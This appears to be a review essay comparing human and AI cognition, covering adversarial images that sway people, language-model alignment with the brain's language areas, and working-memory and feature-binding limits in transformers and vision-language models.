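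Veerabadran and colleagues later used smaller changes and removed the time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two almost identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like a named object. In one experiment, for example, one version of a picture of an omelette was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". About 56% of the time, participants chose the version that a network would favour, when guessing would give 50%. With changes of at most two steps per pixel, they did so 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. Measured from chance, the effect on people was about one-eighteenth as large as the effect on the network. When people were asked to name an altered picture, they made few mistakes even with the largest changes.

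### Guesswork or shared vision

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often tell which label a machine had given to an adversarial image, and took this as a sign that people and machines use some of the same features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and networks, which varied a lot between people and between images. They attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. For example, someone choosing between "school bus" and "jellyfish" for a pattern of yellow and black stripes will probably choose "school bus". When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

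This criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. Both versions came from the same picture, so its overall colours and shapes could not favour either answer. People also gave different answers about the same pair depending on whether they were asked which version was more cat-like or which was more truck-like. A general preference for the clearer picture would not produce that pattern.

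The shared weakness does not seem to come from brain-like wiring. Veerabadran and colleagues compared images made with convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual cortex, with images made with attention-based networks, whose design came from language processing. Both kinds of image swayed people, but participants who had to choose between them picked those from the attention-based networks about 61% of the time. The researchers conclude that people and networks both pick up subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, the weakness comes from the pictures that both learn from, and a very different system that learned from the same pictures might share it.

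Veerabadran and colleagues also suggest that the changes affect people much less because people learn from richer experience, use their vision for many tasks, perceive objects in three dimensions and have feedback connections in the visual cortex. They cite studies in which networks became harder to fool when engineers gave them more training data, several tasks, depth information or feedback connections. Much of the networks' extra weakness therefore appears to depend on how engineers build and train them.

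Adversarial changes to images affect people much more when they are made with networks trained to resist such changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used these networks to alter pictures of animals, which people saw for a fifth of a second before choosing among nine categories. With the largest changes in the main tests, about 90% of people's answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had hardly any effect.

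The largest of these changes, spread evenly over a picture, would shift each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, only slightly more than the maximum of 16 in Veerabadran and colleagues' untimed experiments. Some of the altered pictures may contain a faint cat or frog, so a person who reports one has not clearly made a mistake. But the specially trained networks reacted much as people did, although people needed changes about twice as strong for the same effect.

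## Language models and the brain's language areas

Researchers have compared language models with the brain much as they have compared image networks with it. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues gave language models the same sentences and stories that people had read or heard during brain recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted the recordings better, as Lin, Zhu and Schuler recount in *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (2025). Schrimpf's team found that even untrained models predicted the recordings to some extent, and took this as a sign that the transformer design suits language.

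If a model has to work like the brain to predict words well, it might come to share the brain's limits as it improves. But the recordings came from the brain's language areas, which do less than their name might suggest.

### What the language areas do

The language areas are in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. Researchers locate them by scanning people as they read sentences and then lists of made-up words, and finding the places that respond more to the sentences. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that these areas respond when people hear, read or produce sentences. They do not respond reliably when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer programs or think about what someone else believes.

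Brain damage provides stronger evidence. Some people with global aphasia have lost all but a handful of words, usually after a stroke, but can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. Evidently, an adult who has learned to reason can do it without working language areas. But these adults could use language before they lost it, so they don't show whether language helps people learn to reason. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) suggests studying this by following how children's thinking develops along with their language.

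### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of language skill. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts and an understanding of other people. "The letters from my aunt is in the drawer" contains a formal mistake. "The letters are in the drawer, so the drawer must be empty" is grammatical, but the reasoning is wrong.

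Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of the time had nearly human-level formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Models have since improved, but the distinction still matters here because the brain's language areas mainly support formal competence.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested which of the two correlates with brain alignment. They studied eight Pythia language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters (mostly connection strengths), at 34 points in their training on about 300 billion tokens. They compared each version with five sets of brain recordings. From every model they selected the same number of units, choosing those that responded more to sentences than to a control, which is how neuroscientists identify language areas.

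Alignment with the brain's language areas hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens of training, then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly level. Formal competence, or knowledge of grammar, followed a similar course. One test of it, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" than to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" Scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising after alignment had levelled off, and they predicted alignment significantly less well than the grammar scores did.

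Two measures that both rise early and then level off will correlate even if neither causes the other. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, therefore used a more specific sign of language processing. Language depends more on the left half of the brain, so they measured how much better a model predicted activity in the left half than in the right as people listened to *The Little Prince*. The left-side advantage appeared abruptly during training, over the same period as the model's grasp of grammar. The model's progress in arithmetic, matching brackets, science questions and common-sense reasoning followed different courses. The same link with grammar appeared in two other models, and in French and Chinese listeners.

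People do most of their reasoning outside the brain's language areas, so a model's alignment with those areas is weak evidence about limits on its reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues would like to compare models with the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas involved in logical reasoning, but they say suitable recordings do not exist. The texts in the public datasets don't reliably engage those areas. Studies that do engage them, for example by giving people easy and hard sums, usually report one average response for all the hard sums instead of a response to each.

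Models may not separate language from reasoning as the brain does. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, 2025) reports that switching off the 1% of units most responsive to language disrupted models' ability to predict words. Switching off units selected as counterparts of the brain's multiple demand network harmed mathematical reasoning in some models but not in others.

### Evidence that better models become more brain-like

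For several years, larger language models seemed to match the brain better. Antonello (2023) found in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* that each doubling of a model's size improved predictions of brain activity by about the same amount, and that the larger models predicted about 15% better than the smaller ones. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier compared 28 language models in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) and also found that larger and more capable ones predicted brain activity better.

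The largest study, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people. Among the language models, alignment with the scans had a correlation of 0.89 with a combined score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Among the vision models, its correlation with accuracy at labelling photographs was 0.53. In a linear fit, alignment accounts for about 79% of the variation in the language models' scores and 28% of the variation in the vision models' accuracy. Shen and colleagues see this as convergent evolution, like the separate evolution of camera-like eyes in octopuses and vertebrates.

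The striking figure for language covers the whole cortex, not just the language areas. The researchers compared brain activity in the four people as they looked at photographs with activity in language models given captions of those photographs. The match was especially close in areas involved in memory, emotion and abstract concepts.

The method of comparison is also open to doubt. Shen and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether items that are similar in one system are also similar in the other. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested CKA on brain recordings of people reading and listening. When they gave a model random strings of tokens instead of the real text, the score should have dropped sharply, but it stayed about the same. CKA even gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. It might work better with photographs and captions, but that would need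 to be tested separately.

Even if the scores are sound, the correlation could arise because larger models with better training do better on most measures, including alignment. Alignment also correlated at 0.76 with scores on a set of hard mathematics problems, although the participants were not doing mathematics in the scanner.

Shen and colleagues also found that alignment rose before performance did during training, and suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability. But the order alone doesn't show that higher ability depends on those representations, since a model presumably also learns where commas go before it learns any chemistry.

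### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a reason to expect convergence. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, photographs, sentences and sounds are all partial records of one world, and networks that learn from them well enough will come to represent that world in the same way. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are imperfect reflections of an ideal reality. A network trained only on text and another trained only on pictures might both represent dogs as similar to wolves and very different from teapots, because dogs actually are.

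Huh and colleagues gave several reasons why this might happen. Networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones are better at finding them. Training on more tasks also leaves fewer representations that work for all of them.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reasoned that if brains and networks represent the same world, whatever makes networks converge should also make them more like brains. They reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and concluded that the evidence supports this hypothesis, but the findings they summarize are more mixed. One study found that training models to follow varied instructions improved their alignment with the brain by 6% on average, while another found no benefit from such training after accounting for model size. A third found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain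 nearly as well as models trained on billions.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not imply that networks will share the brain's limits. It predicts that networks converge on an accurate picture of the world, so they would resemble brains only to the extent that brains have one too. A network that kept improving could correctly represent things that people get wrong or never notice, and its alignment with the brain would then level off or fall.

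### Where the gains from size stop

More recent studies suggest that alignment does level off. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) compared models from three families with brain scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. In one family, Qwen2.5, the average difference between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was 0.000, and both did slightly better than the 7-billion model. The smallest models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, did clearly worse.

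Part of the earlier gain from size may have come from the method. Larger models represent each word with a longer list of numbers, which gives researchers more to predict brain activity from. Lin and colleagues point out that this can improve the prediction even if the extra numbers have nothing to do with how people process language. In one of their datasets, they fit as many as 9,216 weights using only about 200 to 300 sentences per person.

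To separate the effects, Lin and colleagues used the activity of untrained Pythia models of different sizes, whose connection strengths were still random, to predict two sets of brain scans and three sets of reading times. An untrained network has not been trained on any English, but its activity still depends on which words came before and in what order. The researchers then did the same with the fully trained models and subtracted the untrained score from the trained one to measure what training added.

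On four of the five datasets, larger untrained models predicted the data better than smaller ones at every layer depth tested. The gain from training mostly shrank as models got larger, and the decrease was significant in 14 of 20 comparisons. On both sets of brain scans and one set of reading times, the gain fell to about zero once models had a few billion parameters. Lin and colleagues suggest that language models may differ substantially from people in how they process sentences, and that the difference grows with model size.

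AlKhamissi and colleagues found a larger effect of training, with untrained models reaching only about half the alignment of trained ones. The way researchers divide their recordings may explain some of the disagreement. If sentences about accordions are in both the data used to fit the weights and the data used to test them, part of a model's score can come from the shared topic alone. AlKhamissi and colleagues kept each topic in only one of the two sets, which halved the trained models' scores and reduced the untrained models' scores even more. Lin and colleagues divided one set of scans into 30-second chunks, so parts of the same story could end up in both sets. This may have raised their untrained models' scores and made training look less useful than it was.

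But AlKhamissi and colleagues also found no gain from size. When they used the same number of units from each Pythia model, average alignment fell from the model with 1 billion parameters to the one with 6.9 billion. It is therefore fairly certain that alignment stops improving at a modest size, but much less certain that it gets worse afterwards.

The models stopped improving while their match to the brain was still imperfect. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested a small model, SmolLM2. By the end of training, it reached the estimated noise ceiling on one set of recordings but only 5% of the ceiling on another. Either these models fail to do something that the language areas do, or the recordings and ceiling estimates are not good enough for us to tell.

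### Training models to be unlike the brain

A correlation cannot show whether a language model's abilities depend on its resemblance to the brain. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) therefore tried to remove the resemblance and see what else the models lost. They used three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama) and brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or a set of stories.

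Merlin and Toneva attached a component to each model that predicted the scans from the model's activity. Ordinary training would adjust the model to improve these predictions, but they reversed the adjustment to make the predictions worse. They also kept training the model to predict words in the stories, to preserve that ability. For comparison, they trained other models the same way but with the scans in a shuffled order, so the reversed training had no information about the text to remove.

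The researchers compared only pairs of models that predicted words about equally well but differed significantly in alignment. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models met both conditions for six of the eight readers. The researchers then ran more than 200 tests of what linguistic information the models' activity contained, such as a word's part of speech.

On average, the misaligned models lost to the comparison models more often than they won. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with *Harry Potter*. GPT-2's results with the other stories were inconsistent because the procedure had removed less of the alignment. The misaligned models also did worse on average in each of the five areas tested, which included grammar, meaning and reasoning, but the difference wasn't significant in any single area. These figures measure how often one model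 reliably beat the other, not how much ability the misaligned models lost.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the scans better. These models did better than the comparison models in every setting, but in some settings the original model, before this training, did better than both.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Their experiment is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the alignment themselves. But the brain's language areas respond to grammar and meaning, so removing everything from a model that helps predict their activity will probably remove some information about grammar and meaning too. The model may become less competent because it lost that information, whether or not it ever processed the information the way a brain does. A stricter comparison would remove something else that depends on the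 text, such as the length or frequency of each word, and check whether competence falls as much. The misaligned models also still predicted words in the stories about as well as the others, so they did not need the lost alignment for word prediction, the main task language models are trained to do.

Oota and colleagues compressed models by storing the connection strengths with fewer digits. On a shorter version of the same set of tests, the compressed models did worse at grammar, word forms and following a text from sentence to sentence, but most compression methods left brain alignment almost unchanged. Alignment is therefore a poor measure of a model's competence, because a model can lose some linguistic ability and still predict brain activity about as well.

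### Whether needing alignment would imply a human ceiling

Even if Merlin and Toneva are right that language models need some resemblance to the brain, this would not limit the models to human ability. An adding machine has to carry tens just as a schoolchild does, but it adds much faster. Likewise, any system that understands English may have to keep track of which noun goes with which verb, but it might do this much better than people do.

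Training records suggest that language models can keep improving without becoming more aligned with the brain. If every further gain in ability required more alignment, as a straight line through Shen and colleagues' results might suggest, a model that matched the brain perfectly could improve no further. But in their study, the models' alignment had stabilised after about 10% of training, when the models had reached only about half of their eventual scores on two language tests. The Pythia models in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study likewise kept getting better at reasoning and world knowledge after their alignment had levelled off.

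Reading times are more direct evidence about limits, because they show where people have trouble. People slow down at words they don't expect, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is for a model by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave the word)

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context. A word with a probability of one in four has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared surprisal in language models with the reading times of 180 people. Early in training, words with higher surprisal tended to take people longer to read. As the models became better than people at predicting the next word, their surprisal matched reading times less closely. One plausible reason is that an obscure surname slows down most readers, but a model can predict it easily if it appeared thousands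 of times in the training data.

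## Memory limits in people and in language models

On some memory tests, language models make the same kinds of mistakes as people. This is odd, because people have to keep the items in working memory, while a language model can draw on any earlier word in its input.

### How much people can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat back seven digits, letters or words, give or take two. They often do this by grouping items. Someone who hears the letters F, B, I, C, I, A and recognizes the FBI and the CIA has only two things to remember. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made it hard to group items or repeat them silently, and put the limit at about four.

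Psychologists disagree about what causes the limit. One explanation is that people divide a fixed amount of some mental resource among the items, so they remember the shade of one coloured square precisely but the shades of six only roughly. The other is that items remain in memory but interfere with one another. For example, a driver who uses the same car park every day may walk to yesterday's space. Both explanations could be partly right.

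### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person sees one letter at a time and says whether it matches the letter *N* places earlier. With *N* = 2, a sequence might go like this:

| Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| K | none | no match |
| T | none | no match |
| K | K | match |
| R | T | no match |
| T | K | no match |

The last T is a lure because there was a T three places back. Someone who remembers that T but not its position will wrongly answer "match". People do worse as *N* grows, and lures cause most of their false alarms.

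In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave the task to 15 language models from three families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each test sequence had 24 letters, including four lures. The models also saw three solved examples and the correct answers for all earlier letters, so one mistake could not lead to another.

Gong scored the models with a standard measure of sensitivity:

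d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it calls matches. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Guessing gives a score of 0, and 81% hits with 23% false alarms gives a score of about 1.6.

The median score fell from 2.57 at *N* = 1 to 0.52 at *N* = 6. The largest model scored higher, but its score also fell, from 4.28 to 1.15. At *N* = 2, the median model gave false alarms on 79% of the lures that were one place off, but on only 4% of the other non-matches.

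### Finding a letter and using it

The precision and interference accounts of human memory both have counterparts in a transformer, which divides its attention among letters according to their match scores. If the right letter scores 3 points above each of 23 others, it gets only 47% of the attention, while a lead of 6 points gives it 95%. In the precision account, neighbouring letters score almost as high as the right one, so the model partly reads the wrong letter. In the interference account, attention goes to the right letter, but information about other letters also affects the decision.

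Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Gong identified the heads that mattered most for the task and checked where they attended when a model missed a match. The heads had usually found the right letter. In the median model, they gave it at least as much attention as its neighbours on 84% of misses at *N* = 2 and on over 90% at *N* = 3 and 4.

This was not true of the largest model, whose main heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at *N* = 2 and 51% at *N* = 3. Disabling its ten most important heads barely reduced its performance, so it probably relied heavily on heads that Gong did not examine. The evidence that models find the right letter is therefore good for the smaller models but weak for the largest.

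On lures, the heads usually attended to the wrong letter, because they attend to repeats of the current letter and a lure is a repeat at the wrong distance. To avoid the error, the model has to use information about how far back the repeat was. The models' internal activity contained this information, but it had little effect on their answers. Gong trained a simple classifier to read it from that activity. At *N* = 2, the classifier correctly identified a median of 95% of the lures that the model had answered incorrectly, and 99.8% in the largest model.

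Gong then changed the models' activity directly. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half the information about which letter stood at every position except the correct one raised d′ by 0.60. False alarms fell from 23% to 9%, while hits hardly changed. Removing the same amount of information at random had no effect.

This experiment is less decisive than it looks because the precision account also predicts an improvement. If a model reads a lure's letter by mistake, blurring that letter should help. The procedure also requires knowing the right letter, which is part of what the model is supposed to work out. Gong acknowledges this and treats the procedure only as a test of causes. The classifier is better evidence for a failure to use information, although it does not show that leaking letters cause the failure.

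### What a second layer changes

Gong also trained small transformers on the task from scratch. Those with one attention layer got worse as *N* grew, from a d′ of 2.67 to 2.15. If attention gives fixed shares to the current letter and the letter *N* back, the network's decision depends on a sum of two separate contributions, and such a sum cannot test whether the letters are the same. Suppose the letters are A and B:

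score(AA) + score(BB) = score(AB) + score(BA)

The two matches have the same total score as the two non-matches, because both totals add up the same four contributions. The matches therefore cannot both score higher than the non-matches, so a one-layer network has to make the comparison through attention, where every other letter competes.

In a two-layer network, the first layer can copy the letter from *N* places back to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters. The decline disappeared in these networks, which scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every *N* when they learned their own codes for position. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, likewise found that a two-layer transformer can learn to do working-memory tasks perfectly.

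The 15 language models had 6 to 48 layers, which is deep enough for this method. They probably failed to learn it because they trained on ordinary text, where it rarely matters which letter stood exactly three places back. So training can remove the limit on this task without a new kind of network.

### Whether people and models fail for the same reason

Gong concludes that the models' limit resembles the one that interference theories propose for people. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people and models may face the same problem of selecting the relevant item from among similar ones. But very different systems can face that problem. A phone with three contacts called Anna can call the wrong one, for example, so having this problem tells us little about whether a system resembles a brain.

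Gong could also inspect the models to check whether a wrong answer came from finding the wrong letter or from misusing the right one. Researchers cannot distinguish these two causes in people from behaviour alone. The interference account therefore fits people's errors but is still a hypothesis about them, and the results from models do not confirm it.

The comparison also gives the models an advantage, because the letters stay in a model's input but disappear from a person's screen. A person with the letters printed on a page could count back two places with a finger and would rarely fall for a lure. People may fail at the ordinary task partly because they have forgotten some of the letters, whereas the models fail with every letter still available.

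### Outdated information

Interference can also come from information that was once correct. For example, the latest blood pressure reading in a patient's record may follow dozens of earlier ones. When old information disrupts memory for new information, psychologists call this proactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools". A model read a stream in which each category received between 3 and 400 values in turn, and then had to give the latest value for each. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values:

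accuracy ≈ a − b × log(number of values)

A model that lost 15 percentage points of accuracy when the number of values doubled from 10 to 20 would lose another 15 when it doubled from 100 to 200. In most errors, the model gave an earlier value from the same category. Larger models declined more slowly, but a longer context window (the maximum amount of text a model can read) did not help.

To check that the length of the text was not the cause, Wang and Sun kept it constant and varied how many categories they asked about. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right about two categories but got less than 5% right when asked about all 46.

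When Wang and Sun told the models to forget all earlier values for a category, accuracy at 100 values improved by less than ten percentage points, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which the model seemed to have already answered the question, and then present the remaining values as a new task. With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values as it normally did with 30 to 45.

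Wang and Sun contrast this with older studies of people, whose accuracy levels off as outdated information accumulates. People seem to detach an old value from its label when a new one arrives, and they can deliberately forget when told to. But people can hold far fewer current values than language models can. Someone who can hold about four items in memory could not report 46, even if each category had only ever had one value.

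People and models also tend to forget different things. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first value or the latest. Every model recalled the first value more accurately overall. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. In comparable experiments with people, new information usually disrupts memory of the old, although this depends on the task.

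Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the early parts of a text have more influence in a transformer because every later position can draw on them. They did not test this. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention has no mechanism for suppressing selected entries and proposes adding one. If either explanation is right, the models' trouble with outdated values comes from features of transformers that human memory does not obviously have.

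### How many pairs a model can hold

Even without updates, a model can lose track of which value belongs to which name. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of names, each paired with a one-word task, and asked for the task paired with one of the names. They define a model's capacity as the number of pairs at which its accuracy falls halfway from its one-pair level to chance. If a model is right 96% of the time with one pair and guessing would be right 4% of the time, its capacity is the number of pairs at which its accuracy reaches 50%.

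In detailed tests of 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with size:

capacity = c × (number of parameters)^0.82

According to this formula, doubling a model's size multiplies its capacity by about 1.8. The exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.25.

A broader test of 30 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, suggested that size matters less than training. The median capacity was 3 pairs for models with older training recipes and 16 for models with newer ones. Pythia, an older family, stayed between 3 and 6 pairs as its size grew 29-fold. Qwen2.5, a newer family, rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to 24, the test's maximum, at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The detailed tests showed no clear effect of the training recipe after accounting for size, but that analysis included only three newer models.

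The two tests also gave different capacities for OPT-1.3B, 10 pairs in one and about 38 in the other, although they defined capacity in almost the same way. The fact that some models score close to Miller's seven or Cowan's four is therefore weak evidence that they share human memory limits. Ravulapalli and Chadha themselves warn that a human-looking curve does not establish that a model has human-like memory.

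Unrelated text reduces recall too. With eight pairs in the list, the median accuracy of eight models fell from 54% to 20% when 256 tokens of filler came between the list and the question.

A very small transformer, with 5 million parameters, learned to hold about 3.7 pairs when it was trained only on this task. The formula's prediction of 0.14 pairs for a model of that size is meaningless, so comparing the two numbers does not show how much the training helped. Among the runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the training time by roughly four to six.

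Practice can also improve human memory, but apparently in a different way. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported that a student had learned to repeat about 80 digits after more than 200 hours of practice. He was a runner and grouped the digits into running times. His memory for letters stayed at about six, which suggests that he had found a way around the limit without raising it.

### Stronger models

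The models in the N-back and pairs experiments were small by the standards of 2026. Chattaraj and Raj tested stronger ones, including Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170.3 and GPT-5 scored 99.2 on their measure of how well a model recalls the latest value, where a perfect score is about 188. Evidently, a language model can overcome much of this interference without a written instruction to forget.

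The lowest scores may partly reflect problems with the test. OpenAI's o1 scored 22.0, which is what a model would get if it were always right with three values and never right with ten or more. Yet o1 could name the first of 300 values without a mistake. Such a sudden drop could come from unusable answers as well as from interference. Chattaraj and Raj also report that larger models were no better at recalling the latest value, contrary to Wang and Sun. But Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of commercial models, and they list GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, as the same size as GPT-5.

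Newer models still fail when a task combines enough demands. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and others on long texts. Several did well at first, but all did much worse as the tasks got harder. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites a study in which the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 instructions given at once.

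On other tests, the problem has almost disappeared. In OpenAI's "eight-needle" test, a model must pick out the right one of eight similar items in a long text. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% with texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with texts of up to a million. Astra might still do poorly on Wang and Sun's experiment, which had 400 competing items, but its scores show that length alone is not enough to make a strong model confuse similar items.

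### Notes and tools

In 2025, Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reason in writing before they answer, and only one of the reasoning versions was better at giving the latest value instead of an outdated one. Some reasoning versions could not finish with more than about 100 values per category because they ran out of room for their reasoning. In a later version of the paper, Wang and Sun report the same decline in reasoning models with no limit on how much they could write. Models could correctly state that the answer was the last value and then give an earlier one.

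One possible reason is that a chain of thought only grows. If a model writes "tools: hammer" and later "tools: ruler", both notes stay in its input, and the first becomes another outdated value. A person with paper can cross out the old note. With 46 rows on a sheet, someone could work through all 18,400 entries of the longest stream while remembering only one at a time, which would take about 26 hours at five seconds per entry.

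A model with access to files and a programming tool can do the same thing much faster by writing a short program that stores one value per category and replaces it whenever a new one arrives. The program would process the whole stream in well under a second, and old values would not interfere because they are no longer stored. Wang and Sun's tests therefore measure what models can do with text alone, as the N-back task measures what people can do without paper.

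Notes have to contain the right information, though. *MINTEval* (2026) tested models on long records full of changes, such as the revision histories of Wikipedia pages. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the full text, it correctly answered over 80% of questions about a single item, far more than systems that stored notes or searched for relevant passages did. Those systems shortened the text the model had to read, but they could leave out the answer.

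## Mixing up the features of objects

Some language models lose track of which task belongs to which name, and people can make a similar error about what they see. Someone who glimpses a red square and a blue circle will sometimes report a blue square. The psychologist Anne Treisman called such errors illusory conjunctions. To avoid them, a person or a network must keep track of which property belongs to which object, which is called binding.

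### Illusory conjunctions in people

In 1980 Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed that the visual system first registers colours and shapes separately, across the whole scene at once, and that attention then joins the features at one location before moving to the next. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* explains that much of the evidence came from search tasks. People quickly find a blue square among red squares, however many there are. If the other items are red squares and blue triangles, people have to check them one by one, so each extra item makes the search longer.

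In 1982 Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people three coloured letters with black digits on either side. The participants had to name the digits first and then describe the letters, and they often gave one letter the colour of another. *Demystifying visual awareness* offers another explanation for these errors, which is that reporting the digits and letters together may be too complex a task to do at a glance. Treisman and Schmidt had also adjusted the display time until the task was hard but not impossible, and at that level of difficulty people are likely to make the most obvious kinds of mistake.

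Later experiments in *The eye that binds* suggest that many of the errors are real misperceptions. Most participants recombined features more often than they made other kinds of error, though people varied a lot. Participants usually reported the left letter first, and they were more confident and more accurate about it overall. Yet they recombined its features more often than those of the right letter, whereas guessing would probably have produced the opposite pattern.

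People usually mix up only features that are close together. According to *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*, damage to the brain's parietal areas, which help direct attention, can make people combine features that are far apart. This fits Treisman's view that attention selects which features to join. Healthy people rarely make these errors when they have enough time to look at each object.

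### Three ways to represent a scene

A simple calculation shows how features can get mixed up. Suppose a system represents each object with four numbers, for red, blue, square and circle, and represents a scene by adding its objects together:

red square + blue circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

blue square + red circle = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The two scenes get the same code, so nothing that reads only the code can tell them apart.

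The system could instead have one number for each combination: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. The first scene is then (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 1, 0). But with eight colours, eight shapes, eight sizes and eight textures, the system would need 4,096 numbers instead of 32. It also couldn't apply what it learned about one combination to another. A shopper who knows that red strawberries are ripe can guess that red raspberries are too, but a system with unrelated codes for the two would have to learn each fact separately.

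A third option is to keep a separate list of features for each location. The system can then use the same code for "red" everywhere without confusing the scenes, as long as it reads the right location. Vision transformers, which process images, start out this way, dividing a picture into patches and keeping a list of numbers for each. Many also have a summary token, a single list that collects information from the whole picture.

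Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much a vision transformer called DINOv2-Large records about which features go together. They showed it pictures of 18 objects in various colours and shapes, and trained small programs to work out from its activity which of 64 possible objects were present. Their measure was

binding information = 1 − (uncertainty left after reading the activity) / (uncertainty before)

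The summary token contained 48.5% of the information and the full set of patches contained 92.2%. Part of each figure comes from knowing which colours and shapes are present. After the researchers subtracted that part, a program limited to weighted sums could recover only 0.8% of the remaining information from the summary token, while a program that could also multiply pairs of numbers recovered 38%. The token therefore seems to record some colour-shape combinations, although Huang and colleagues found that it builds many of them from codes for colour and shape that different combinations share.

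These figures measure what information is in the network's activity, but not whether the network uses it. Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, usually receive all the patches, so they may have nearly all the information they need and still mix up features.

### Human-like errors in vision-language models

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on several tasks that require processing many objects.

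In the search task, the models had to detect whether a picture contained a target. They never missed a green circle among red circles, even with 50 objects. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more.

In the counting task, the models were accurate for up to about five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six. People who have no time to count one by one can reliably judge about four to six objects. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike. Campbell and colleagues explain this by interference, in which objects with similar codes are hard to keep apart. This is broader than Treisman's error, which can't account for miscounting identical red squares, because swapping their features doesn't change how many there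 are.

The third task, describing a scene, tested feature mixing more directly. The researchers counted groups of three objects in which one pair shared one feature and another pair shared a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. Such a group could lead a model to report a yellow X. The models made more mistakes when a picture contained more of these groups. Not every false report is a binding error, though. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that a model can report an object that isn't there even if it assigns features correctly.

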